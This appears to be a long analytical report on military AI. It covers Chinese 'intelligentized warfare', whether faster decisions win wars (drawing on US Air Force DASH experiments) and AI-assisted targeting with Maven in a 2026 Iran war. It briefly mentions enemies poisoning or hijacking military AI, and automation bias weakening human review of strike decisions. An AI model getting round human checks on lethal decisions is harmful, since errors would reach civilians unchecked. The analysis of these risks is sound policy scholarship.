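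Chinese military writers also expect a contest over the enemy's thinking, in what they call the cognitive domain. Li Yi writes in the *People's Daily* that the aim is to weaken enemy commanders' will to resist and their ability to make decisions, with methods that include cultural messages and steering public opinion. Dong Jianmin, writing in another official newspaper, wants to analyse an enemy's decisions as they happen and ultimately control the enemy's consciousness. Propaganda, decoys and jamming already serve Li's more modest aim, but nobody has shown a way to do what Dong wants.

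### Speed as one aim among several

Dahm notes that PLA authors like to cite Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) and see decision-making as its bottleneck. Dong Jianmin's explanation is that the brain and senses can't absorb a flood of constantly changing information, so by the time an unaided commander decides, the decision may be useless. He concludes that passing orders down through each level of command will no longer work.

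*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the PLA's senior staff made a similar argument. In 2016 the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission called for more AI in planning and command. The Party runs the armed forces through this commission. PLA researchers also studied Deep Green, a DARPA project from the 2000s that aimed to simulate possible courses of action for a commander during a battle. Its designers wanted to keep the enemy "firmly inside our decision cycle".

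An army can also gain the advantage by slowing the enemy's decisions. Suppose a Chinese headquarters needs 30 minutes for each decision and its opponent needs 20. If AI halves the Chinese time to 15 minutes, the PLA makes four decisions for every three of the opponent's, but its officers have to hand decisions to a machine. If the PLA instead attacks the opponent's network and triples the opponent's time to 60 minutes, it makes two decisions for every one of the opponent's, and its officers can still take 30 minutes over each decision and make it themselves.

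Some of the other aims have little to do with speed. A weapon may lie dormant for months, and a campaign to undermine an enemy's confidence may take years. Writers favour swarms of cheap drones partly because an enemy must spend more to stop them than they cost. The PLA also wants AI to make its exercises more realistic, since few of its soldiers have ever fought in a war. Many officers also see a chance to catch up with the United States. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the commission's science and technology body, compared this to a car overtaking on a curve by taking the bend more tightly.

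### The battlefield singularity

The *battlefield singularity* is the point at which combat becomes too fast for the human mind to follow. Chen Hanghui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, described it in an article for China Military Online on 18 March 2016. Three days earlier, AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, had won its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The match greatly impressed the PLA, which held workshops on what it meant for military command.

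Kania's 2017 report introduced Chen's idea of a singularity to many English-speaking readers. In her summary, AI and closer integration of people with machines speed up decisions and operations until commanders can no longer take part in each one. Commanders would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", keeping final authority over the fighting without making every choice. Machines would become the main fighters. People would remain planners, administrators and commanders, although the word "singularity" suggests a war without them.

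Go is a weak guide to this question because both players see the whole board, agree on the rules, and take turns. AlphaGo could not make two moves while Lee was still considering one, so its victory showed that a machine could choose better moves in a very complicated game, but it didn't show whether moving faster helps. An air battle rewards speed because the enemy doesn't wait, but pilots also have to act on partial and false information, which a Go program never has to do.

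The evidence that the PLA as a whole expects a singularity is thin. Kania attributed the idea to "certain PLA thinkers", citing only Chen's article. She also wrote that the PLA had no consensus theory of AI in warfare and that its thinking was early and speculative. Others who took up the phrase dropped her caveats. A year later, in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre wrote that Chinese military academics had speculated about a singularity. CNAS wrote that "we are hurtling toward" it in *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), the announcement of an interview with him. Scharre may be right, but the phrase's spread among Americans is not evidence of how many Chinese officers believe in a singularity.

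### The Party and the machine

The Party wants to keep military decisions at the top. Xi is its general secretary, chairman of the Central Military Commission and commander-in-chief of the commission's joint operations centre, according to NDU Press (2020), the US National Defense University's publisher. If AI speeds up battles only when low-level units act without asking permission, the Party has to choose between speed and control.

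Kania gives reasons to think the PLA could go either way on delegating decisions to machines. PLA commanders already use information technology to bypass the headquarters below them and direct individual units, a practice called "skip-echelon command". She interprets this partly as a sign that they distrust their subordinates. Leaders who distrust their officers might prefer software, which they could program to follow their plan exactly. But leaders who hate to delegate might be just as reluctant to delegate to a machine. They also worry that an AI could say something politically unacceptable. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after one or both had criticised the Party as "corrupt and incompetent". A military AI that gave similar answers could also be shut down.

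According to Mayer, the *Science of Military Strategy* favours control from the top and presents AI as a way to make centralised decisions faster. This could work well when, for example, software reduces a thousand reports to one reliable map and a general in Beijing can decide in ten minutes instead of two hours. But the reports still have to reach Beijing and the order has to reach the unit. An enemy will try to cut both connections, which would do the most harm to a commander who controls everything through the network.

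Dahm thinks foreign analysts exaggerate this weakness. He rejects the idea that PLA units would fall apart or behave haphazardly if they lost contact with headquarters. In his account, the PLA believes it can build command into its plans and systems before a war, so that a cut-off unit already knows what to do. This approach resembles the cleared target lists General Leaf recommended after Kosovo, but on a much larger scale. It allows fast action without giving junior officers much freedom, because senior commanders have already made the choices.

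Deciding everything in advance becomes a problem when the situation changes. Suppose a blockade plan requires ships that lose contact to keep enforcing the blockade until they receive new orders. After three days the two governments agree to a pause, but jamming prevents the message from reaching four ships. Those ships will keep stopping merchant vessels, as the plan requires, and the leadership will be unable to call them off in time. The plan could instead require ships to withdraw after a day without contact, but then an enemy could end the blockade by jamming them for a day.

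Yuan Yun and two co-authors at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, its main think tank, offered a more detailed answer in the *PLA Daily* in April 2019. They divide decisions by level of war, as Iida reports:

| Level | What AI may decide | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Most fast reactions, including the choice of targets and permission to attack in air, missile and network defence | Direct command where politics is sensitive, the objective is special or the surroundings are complex |
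| Campaign | Part of the planning, target selection and allocation of forces | The remaining decisions |
| Strategic | Nothing; it only assists | The timing of the start and end of combat, personnel, and weapons that could cause mass casualties |

This division is clearer than anything in Allen and Husain's articles. Yuan's group leaves the decisions to start and end the fighting to people, even if AI improves rapidly. Husain left open who would decide to end it.

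The exception for sensitive cases is the hard part. Software defending a Chinese airfield during a crisis over Taiwan might detect an unidentified aircraft approaching. It could be an attacker or an American patrol plane, and shooting down a patrol plane could start a war between two nuclear powers. Yuan's group wants a person in command in such cases, but the software would have to recognise that the case is sensitive and leave the officer time to look at it. Nearly every shot would be sensitive in the first hours of such a crisis, so people would have to make most of the decisions just when machine speed seemed most useful. Commanders could hand over more decisions later, in open war.

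### Officers who doubt that machines can command

Wang Ronghui, of the Army Academy of Armored Forces, wrote in 2019 that people would remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare". He regards big data and deep learning as products of human wisdom that can't surpass human creativity or flexibility, so he places people at the centre of the OODA loop. Li Renbo and Huang Jin were wary for more practical reasons, arguing in a 2017 article that AI is not all-powerful and that the PLA should apply it where there is a real military need.

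Some Chinese military writers are both enthusiastic and doubtful about intelligentized warfare. In January 2020, Xu Chunlei and Yang Wenzhe co-wrote two *PLA Daily* articles, published a week apart. The first, written with a third co-author, described what intelligentized warfare would leave unchanged, including the central place of people. The second, written with a different co-author, listed what would change and introduced the "command brain". The two articles are compatible if the commander sets the aim and the machine works out how to achieve it, but they do not address what happens when the two disagree and there is no time to resolve the disagreement.

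Wang's argument is also weaker than he makes it sound. People can build a machine that outperforms them. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, which none of its designers could have done. A stronger reason for human command is that someone has to decide what the fighting is for. Even if a machine found a better way to take an island than any general could, the Party would still have to decide whether the island was worth a war with the United States. Party writers have good reason to agree, because an army that let software settle such questions would no longer be under the Party's command.

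These articles suggest that the PLA is less likely to rush to remove people from the loop than some foreign observers fear. Kania suggested in 2017 that the PLA might be less opposed to doing so than the US military, but she thought full autonomy unlikely in the near term, partly because of the PLA's habit of centralising control. Iida, with several more years of articles to read, found a firmly entrenched view that people should have the final say at higher levels. But the PLA had no consensus on how people and machines should share decisions, or even on a term for joint decisions.

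### The obstacles Chinese experts describe

The best evidence on what holds the PLA back in military AI comes from Bresnick's study for CSET. He searched a large Chinese database for journal articles on the subject published between 2020 and 2022, read the 130 relevant ones in full, and focused on the 59 that discussed barriers to developing or fielding the technology. People at the PLA or its universities wrote 20 of these, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 were by authors whose employer was unknown. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the military, the defence industry or other parts of the state.

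Bresnick's sources were writing mainly for other Chinese specialists, which makes them more useful than speeches meant for foreigners. But they had reasons to hold back, since criticising the PLA can damage a career. Bresnick therefore treated their recommendations as evidence of weakness. If an engineer wrote that China should develop better undersea sensors, Bresnick took this as a sign that the existing ones weren't good enough. This method is sensible, but it can exaggerate China's weaknesses, because every navy wants better sensors. The study also can't show how common pessimism is, since Bresnick selected the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles.

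Data is one of the main worries. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. China hasn't fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training its weapons. Exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Some writers add that even in a war, confusion and enemy deception would make it hard to label the data correctly. An image program that has learned from parked tanks on a training ground may not recognise a burnt-out tank under a net, or may keep reporting it as a threat.

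Several recommend ways around the shortage of combat data, such as methods that learn from a few examples or reuse what a program has learned on a similar problem. Others recommend generating artificial data or paying commercial firms to process the data the military has. These methods could reduce the amount of combat data the PLA needs, but they can't supply information that nobody in the PLA has, such as how an American fleet would behave in its second week under attack.

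Authors also complain that military communication links have too little bandwidth and too much delay, especially for the growing amount of drone video, and that sensors on different platforms are hard to combine. The plan for centralised command depends on these links, and the problem isn't solved. In May 2026 Chen, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, described a paper on AI in electronic warfare that Chinese defence engineers had published on 29 April. The engineers described radar and communications far more resilient than anything now in the field as something China could achieve in the future.

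The experts also doubt the programs. They call current AI "weak" because it handles only narrow tasks, and some say it can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. They worry that commanders won't trust recommendations they can't understand, but also that commanders will trust the system too much, a problem known as automation bias. An enemy could also corrupt the training data or take over the system. Researchers at Tsinghua University, one of China's leading technical universities, wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers. Bresnick thinks this may be an overstatement, although most of the experts he reviewed also believe the United States is ahead.

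Outside assessments reach similar conclusions. Lee, a China analyst, concluded in *Overtaking on the Curve* (2023) that the PLA was still "far from implementing revolutionary uses" of AI in defence. But both studies rest on evidence from before 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then. Better models should help the PLA recognise images and sort reports, but they do less to overcome paper records, jammed links or a lack of combat experience.

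### AI commanders in simulated wars

The PLA can't easily get combat experience, so its researchers try to produce a substitute on computers. One of its tools is *Mozi*, a wargame with human players that covers joint operations from the campaign level down to the tactical level. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), its makers modeled it on *Command: Modern Air Naval Operations*, a commercial game that the United States and many NATO partners use. The PLA has begun to use *Mozi* for training and education, and *Mozi* also serves as a platform for creating and training AI agents.

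In a May 2024 paper, a team led by Jia Chenxing, a senior engineer at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College, described a virtual commander with supreme authority over the simulated forces in large war games involving all branches of the PLA. The South China Morning Post reported that the program imitates a human commander's experience, thinking and personality, including the flaws. According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*, Jia's team had found that joint simulations gave poor results, partly because they had nobody to play the top commander. The flaws make sense because a perfect commander would get better results in the simulation than a real commander could.

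The researchers use the program only in the laboratory, so it isn't a step towards giving a machine command of an army, but it does make experiments much faster. If officers need two working days to play through a campaign, a team can try about 125 versions of the plan in a year. Software that takes an hour per campaign can run that many in less than a week.

The laboratory could still influence a real war through the plans. If the PLA builds its commanders' choices into plans before the fighting, as Dahm describes, a program that tests thousands of versions helps decide which choices go in. A general would approve the result months in advance, with plenty of time to think, though he might find it hard to reject a plan that had won 900 of 1,000 simulated wars. But those victories are only as reliable as the simulated enemy, and the shortage of combat data that the Chinese writers Bresnick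 reviews complain about makes a realistic enemy harder to build.

Reports about this kind of research need to be read carefully. In a December 2023 paper, Sun Yifeng and his colleagues at the PLA's Information Engineering University described using commercial language models to predict what an enemy force would do in a simulated battle. South China Morning Post's *China's military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* describes a military AI that consulted the models with no human involvement. *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, from the China newsletter Pekingnology, found that the researchers had typed prompts into publicly available chatbots by hand and copied down the answers. By then investors had cut about 36 billion Hong Kong dollars from the market value of Baidu, which makes one of the chatbots. Jia's project may be more substantial, but a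 headline about an AI commander is not enough evidence of that.

The PLA is interested in using language models to support decisions. Experts at its Academy of Military Science want large models that can plan missions, combine satellite images with intercepted messages and help commanders decide quickly, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*.

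### How close this comes to hyperwar

Chen Hanghui's singularity is the Chinese idea nearest to hyperwar. He and the two Americans expect machines to make tactical decisions too quickly for people to keep up, and both accounts leave people in charge of the broader aims. Chen's article came first, so they could have reached this view independently, but PLA writers had been following American debates about robots and autonomy for years. Both accounts start from Boyd's loop.

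Intelligentized warfare as a whole is broader than hyperwar. If AI had shaped the intelligence, plans, weapons and propaganda, a war could be intelligentized even with an officer approving every strike, which the 2017 definition of hyperwar rules out. Allen and Husain wrote about hyperwar as private citizens trying to persuade the Pentagon, while Xi and the Central Committee have made intelligentization an official goal, though they have left its meaning open.

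The largest difference is in how each side would use a decision advantage. Hyperwar is mostly about acting before the enemy can respond. PLA writers also want that, but they focus more on leaving the enemy unable to decide at all. A successful attack on a command system could shorten a war, since isolated units are easier to defeat and their government may give up. It could also make the war harder to stop, because if the PLA has destroyed the communications a president needs to order a ceasefire, units that never receive the order may keep fighting.

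## Does deciding faster win wars?

For all their differences, hyperwar and intelligentized warfare rely on the same argument about speed:

1. The side that finishes its decision cycle first changes the situation before the other side can respond.
2. If this happens again and again, the slower side keeps reacting to events that are already over, until it can no longer act sensibly at all.
3. AI shortens the cycle.
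4. Therefore a force led by AI will beat a force led by people.

Official planners in the United States and China write as if it were settled that deciding faster wins wars. A 2022 Pentagon report on joint command and control called for a decision cycle faster than the enemy's, and researchers writing in the *PLA Daily* the same year expected AI to automate the decision cycle. Johnson objects that both texts leave out the strategic consequences.

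### What Boyd expected speed to do

In advice reprinted in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, Boyd recommended operating inside the adversary's loops "to enmesh adversary in a world of uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder". Speed was a means to that end. A force that changes its actions quickly enough becomes hard to read, so the enemy's understanding of the battle no longer matches what is happening.

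Suppose an attacking tank battalion changes direction every four hours, and the defender needs ten hours to turn a sighting into an order. By the time the defender's reserve reaches a road junction, the tanks will have changed direction at least twice. After a few wasted marches, the defending commander may stop trusting the reports he receives, which would help the attacker more than the hours saved.

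Deciding faster helps only if the attacker's picture of the battlefield is roughly right. A staff that mistakes a wooden decoy for a gun and fires at it six times a day instead of twice only wastes shells faster. A faster cycle also corrects mistakes sooner when the force can see the results of its strikes clearly. But if a burning decoy looks like a burning gun, the staff repeats its original error when it assesses the strike, and the next cycle starts from an even less accurate picture.

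The Second World War offers evidence for and against the claim that repeated surprise ends in collapse. German armoured forces crossed the Meuse in May 1940 and moved faster than the French command could respond, and France signed an armistice six weeks later. In 1941 the same army also outpaced the Soviets, capturing hundreds of thousands of soldiers near Kyiv alone. But the Soviet Union had enough territory and reserves to survive its early bad decisions, and Germany lost the war.

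Critics whom Johnson cites doubt that Boyd's loop is much use outside air combat, for example in civil wars, insurgencies or nuclear crises. They also say it can't be proved wrong. Boyd's admirers reply that he meant the loop as an analogy for how commanders think and adapt, not as a theory of victory. This defends Boyd but weakens the argument that faster decisions win wars, because an analogy can't show that AI-led armies will win.

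Boyd also warned that the faster cycles at lower levels of command have to fit inside the slower ones above, or the force loses cohesion. If a drone unit destroys a bridge within thirty seconds of spotting it, and the corps had planned to cross it in the morning, the unit's speed has hurt its own side.

### What the US Air Force measured

The best public evidence that AI shortens decisions comes from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. In each two-week round, software companies and a military coding team build planning tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Nearly all the figures on DASH come from the Air Force's press office or officers who run the programme.

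In the first round, in April 2025, battle managers had to work out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable for something on a simulated battlefield, from attacking it to rescuing it. They worked unaided first, then handled similar scenarios with the new tools. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that average decision time fell seven-fold, and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions and made about as many errors as people did. Because the unaided run came first, practice may explain some of the gain, though probably not most of it.

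The second round, in July, was about choosing the best weapon for a target. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The article calls this a 400-fold difference, which is the ratio of plans per second, but a commander would have got an answer 120 times sooner.

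Some of those ten plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who helps to lead the programme, didn't say how many, but he described the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software that chose an infrared-guided weapon without taking account of cloud. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. It mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and would have been valid more than 90% of the time with one change to the algorithm.

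The same account reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent thirty seconds checking each of one tool's solutions would need more than 50 hours. In practice the software would have to rank the solutions and show the officer a handful, so much of the decision would depend on how the software ranked them.

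In the third round, in September 2025, people and software tools produced complete courses of action for problems that combined air, sea, space and cyber operations. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

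Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave several reasons for caution about the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most of the staff had trained for air operations and had never faced problems like these. They had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up and reformatted all of those documents for its software. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for making an executable plan, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Software had handled weather badly in the second round, and in the third, weather was a factor only when human referees introduced it.

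These caveats don't explain away the result, because staff officers in a real war would also face unfamiliar problems, too much to read and too little sleep. But everything in the 20 pages was true, whereas a real enemy would try to deceive them. The scores also measure whether a plan was workable, not whether it would have beaten an opponent who expected it.

The gain looks smaller when the software has to do several linked steps and a person has to use the results. In May 2026 the Air Force combined the tools from the earlier rounds. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that, according to one captain, his team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken the week before. That is one officer's estimate, but a five- or sixfold gain is probably closer to what a working headquarters could expect than a 120-fold one.

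### When moving takes longer than planning

Suppose a staff needs 16 hours to plan an attack and the unit then needs 24 hours to move into position, for a cycle of 40 hours. If AI cuts the planning to one hour, the cycle takes 25 hours. The staff plans sixteen times as fast, but the cycle is only 37.5% shorter. Software that planned instantly would save just one more hour, less than a better road that cut the march by four hours.

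Even this overstates the gain if the unit doesn't have to wait for the finished plan. If the first eight hours of the march are the same whatever the staff decides, the unit can set off halfway through the old 16-hour planning period, and the old cycle takes 32 hours. The new one takes 24, so the time saved falls to a quarter of the old cycle.

The saved hours are still useful. If the attack comes 15 hours sooner, the defender has 15 fewer hours to lay mines and bring up reserves. The staff could instead keep the old schedule and spend the time on reconnaissance or a second plan.

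Deciding is the bottleneck when a weapon is already within range of its target and the chance to use it is short. Examples include cyber attacks, jamming, missile defence, close air combat and strikes on a briefly exposed target by an armed drone already overhead. White (2026), of the US Army War College, treats the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Iron Dome air-defence systems as the extreme case, in which software fires without waiting for a human decision. Moving an army, crossing a sea, besieging a city or rebuilding a stock of shells takes days to months, so a faster headquarters saves only a small part of that time.

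Preparing targets faster can matter in an air campaign even when no single strike is urgent. Suppose an air force has enough aircraft and bombs to hit 200 targets a day, but its staff can prepare only 80. Software that speeds up the staff's work could more than double the number of strikes before aircraft or bombs became the limit. The opening of the 2026 war with Iran may have been such a case.

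### Cheap prediction, expensive judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, break a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, and match these to the four steps of Boyd's loop. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as inferring that the shape under a net is probably a howitzer. Judgment means deciding what matters, such as whether destroying the howitzer is worth the risk to the family next door.

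Goldfarb studies the economics of AI, and the argument is mainly economic. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and so want more butter. Similarly, AI makes predictions easier to produce, so armies will make many more of them, and someone has to judge what to do with each one. If software finds 500 possible howitzers a day where analysts used to find ten, somebody has to decide 500 times whether to fire.

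Goldfarb and Lindsay allow for an exception when commanders can state in advance exactly when to act, because one judgment can then cover thousands of cases and a machine can apply it. Whether that works depends on the data and on how hard the judgment is. With plentiful data and clear goals, as in much of logistics, machines can take over. With clear goals but poor data, automation is possible but risky, because the machine may confidently attack the wrong target. Intelligence and planning often involve plenty of data but hard judgments, so people and machines should work together. Strategy and command usually involve poor data and hard judgments, so people keep the advantage there.

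This helps explain the third DASH round. The staff and the software got the same reliable facts and a clear statement of the commander's aims, which is close to the conditions where Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect machines to do best. In real operations, the two researchers expect poor data and difficult judgments to be far more common.

Johnson goes further and argues that AI can't reliably even complement people in understanding a strategic situation. Part of this disagreement is about the word "orient". Goldfarb and Lindsay match it to prediction, which machines already do, while Johnson uses it in Boyd's broader sense, which also covers the ability to discard a picture of the situation that no longer fits. Software may identify every truck in a column without detecting that the column is leaving because its soldiers have mutinied.

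Johnson's other objection is that automating the loop removes the slack that helps contain errors. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who distinguished organisations with slack between their parts, such as universities, from tightly linked systems, in which one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Johnson also cites research showing that automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, gets worse when people are short of time and under stress. If so, a faster cycle makes judgment more valuable but also makes people less likely to use it.

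Johnson's claim that machines can't usefully complement human planners looks too strong after DASH, at least for tactical plans with good data. Goldfarb and Lindsay show that judgment becomes more valuable, but things are often valuable because they are scarce, and an army may do without. Current language models can also offer an opinion on the howitzer and the house, which the software of 2020 could not. The case for human judgment therefore depends less than it did on what machines can do, and more on whose preferences should count. Lindsay defended it on roughly those grounds in an essay that Georgia Tech (2026) republished after the American strikes on Iran, arguing that people, unlike AI systems, have values and commitments about real outcomes.

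Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect the enemy to adapt. If software becomes very good at finding tanks, an intelligent opponent will hide its tanks in places where attacking them would cause a scandal, feed the software false data, or fight in ways its makers didn't foresee. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they forecast that wars with AI will involve uncertainty, friction and constant controversy, and their earlier essay suggests that such wars could last longer and be less decisive.

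### The reply that slow judgment arrives too late

Supporters of speed can accept most of this and still want to go faster. Henley's account of the May 2026 experiment starts from the premise that American forces "must make decisions faster than any adversary". This premise reflects a serious worry that the slower side may lose before it can use its better judgment. If a missile will reach a ship in thirty seconds, a captain who needs sixty to judge correctly that it is hostile will decide too late.

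Whether deciding faster helps depends on how much harm mistakes do. A fast force might make ten decisions, 60% of them right, in the time a slow force makes five, 80% of them right. If mistakes did no harm, the fast force would come out ahead, with six good decisions to four. If each mistake did as much harm as a good decision does good, the slow force would come out ahead, with a net gain of three (four minus one) to the fast force's two (six minus four). In missile defence, a mistake usually wastes an interceptor, so speed justifies many errors. But a mistake can also kill civilians. In 1988 an American cruiser with the Aegis system, one of the most advanced ships of its day, shot down an Iranian passenger plane.

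Another reply is that faster software gives people more time to think. If a plan takes one minute instead of 19, the commander can spend the other 18 deciding whether it is a good idea. Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie's *Human Machine War* includes a chapter by Timothy Grayson whose title presents a partnership of people and machines as the way to faster decisions. But armies can use the saved time to do more tasks instead. In the May 2026 experiment, the captain described the benefit as finishing five or six tasks instead of one.

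White suggests that commanders decide before a fight how confident the software must be before it acts. They would demand near-certainty in a tense crisis and accept less when missiles are already in the air. When its confidence is too low, the software should hold back by default. He also wants teams that try to fool their own side's systems, and random checks in which staff reconstruct a machine's reasoning by hand.

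These are sensible precautions, but a confidence score is only as reliable as the data behind it. Even if the scores are accurate, a 99% threshold allows up to ten mistakes in 1,000 attacks. If an enemy learns to produce signals that the software identifies with high confidence, the threshold offers no protection. White himself warns that such systems act on a forecast without understanding why it should come true.

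### Winning fights and winning the war

Even if AI-led forces won most of their fights, they might not win wars. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States had far more advanced forces than its opponents but failed to win decisively. He uses a standard international relations model to explain how military power can fail to produce a political result.

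In the model, two governments bargain over a prize, and each compares the deal on offer with what it expects from a war. If the prize is worth 100 to each, each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins, and the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning, then the stronger side expects 50 from a war and the weaker side expects 30. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70.

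Now suppose AI raises the stronger side's chance to 85%. That side will no longer accept less than 75. If the weaker side knew this, it would concede as much as 95 to avoid a war. But an advantage that relies on speed and surprise is hard to demonstrate, because doing so gives the opponent a chance to prepare. The weaker side therefore still offers 70 at most, and the two go to war even though both would have preferred a deal.

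The weaker side might then learn from the first weeks of fighting how bad its position is, and settle. This is the best case for speed, since quick early victories would make that position hard to miss. But Lindsay argues that the weaker side may not settle, because a government that risks only machines hasn't shown that it is willing to suffer for its aims. Its opponent may doubt its resolve and look for a way to hurt people. He cites a study of Pakistan which found that militants tended to attack civilians more often after drone strikes. Militants are not a state with an army, but a government that can't keep up with its enemy's targeting has the same reason to choose targets it can hit slowly.

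## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States may have had more aircraft and bombs than prepared targets when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American officers used the Maven Smart System to run much of their part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury. Maven grew out of an older Pentagon project for searching drone video. It is a decision-support system, and the military says people made the final decision on every strike. The campaign is therefore a test of a modest version of the argument for speed, in which software prepares decisions for people to make.

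### From sensor data to an order

Google was the first AI contractor for Project Maven, but it let the contract lapse after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter in 2018, according to Pigman's *AI at war* (2026), an explainer for the news agency AFP. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became the main contractor and extended the software from drone video to most of the kill chain. At a Palantir conference on 12 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how the software works. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports Stanley's account and adds some details.

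Maven gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data, and puts them on one map. If an Iranian missile launcher parked under a bridge, for example, an officer might see a radio transmission and a long shape in a drone image at the same spot. The officer can then ask for a list of one kind of target, such as missile batteries, radar stations or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. From late 2024 Maven included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, so officers could make such requests in ordinary language.

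Maven next identifies the American unit best placed to hit the launcher and proposes a direction of attack and a munition. It might propose an aircraft already nearby over a ship with cruise missiles, because the launcher could drive away before a missile arrived. An officer approves the plan on the same screen by selecting the target and then a strike package. Stanley said that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this. After the strike, the software can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

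A person therefore decides at two points, when accepting the launcher as a target and when accepting the way to attack it, relying mainly on what Maven displays. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg News investigation, reports that a target used to pass through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and weapons crews. Maven now plays a large part from the first intelligence inputs to the later reviews. If all the reviewers check the same record, their checks are not independent, and an error in the record may get past every one of them.

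The Pentagon has since made Maven an official long-term programme. It is also replacing Claude after a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use the model for fully automated strikes or domestic surveillance.

### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to several media reports that Pigman cites. On 8 April the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. These figures give the following rates:

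| Period | Targets | Per day | Per hour | Average gap between targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 42 | 86 seconds |
| Days 2 to 38 | 12,000 | 324 | 14 | 4.4 minutes |
| All 38 days | 13,000 | 342 | 14 | 4.2 minutes |
| CSIS estimate after three weeks | not given | 300–500 | 13–21 | 2.9–4.8 minutes |

The two sources are consistent if the actual pace was near the bottom of the CSIS range. At 500 a day, American forces would have reached 13,000 in 26 days.

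The first row is the most dramatic but the least informative about AI. Planners had drawn up the opening targets before the war, so the 86 seconds measure the time between explosions, not the speed of decisions. The later weeks are a better test of Maven because the staff had to keep adding targets while the enemy moved and hid. They apparently managed more than 300 a day for five weeks.

The total also comes from a government that has an interest in reporting a large number. The White House listed more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, and said all of them were legitimate military targets. The New York Times and other outlets reported visible destruction of civilian facilities.

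Measuring what Maven added would require an earlier campaign that differed only in its software. The 2003 invasion of Iraq comes closest, because the United States also opened that war with a prepared list of targets against a state with air defences. Maven's supporters use it as their baseline. The 1991 Gulf War is the next best. But the usual statistics for both wars count flights or aim points rather than targets, and a single target such as an air base may have a dozen aim points. In 2003 many of the bombs also supported an advancing ground army, whereas Epic Fury was an air and missile campaign. Kosovo is a poor comparison because NATO governments were slow to approve targets, and so is the campaign against Islamic State, because aircraft often waited for a target to appear.

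Even a higher daily strike rate than in Iraq would not show how much AI contributed, because American aircraft now carry more accurate weapons and can hit more targets on each flight. The strike record is consistent with either a large or a small gain from Maven.

### Twenty soldiers for two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which has tested the system in exercises called Scarlet Dragon since late 2020. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. It cites *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief for CSET, the Georgetown research centre.

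Taken literally, this is a hundredfold reduction in people, but the larger group was working in a real war, while the corps developed its methods largely in exercises, where no enemy attacks the headquarters or suddenly changes its behavior. The 20 also depend on people who aren't counted, such as those who run the satellites, maintain the software and update the intelligence databases. Some of the reduction comes from putting eight or nine systems on one screen, which would help even if Maven contained no AI.

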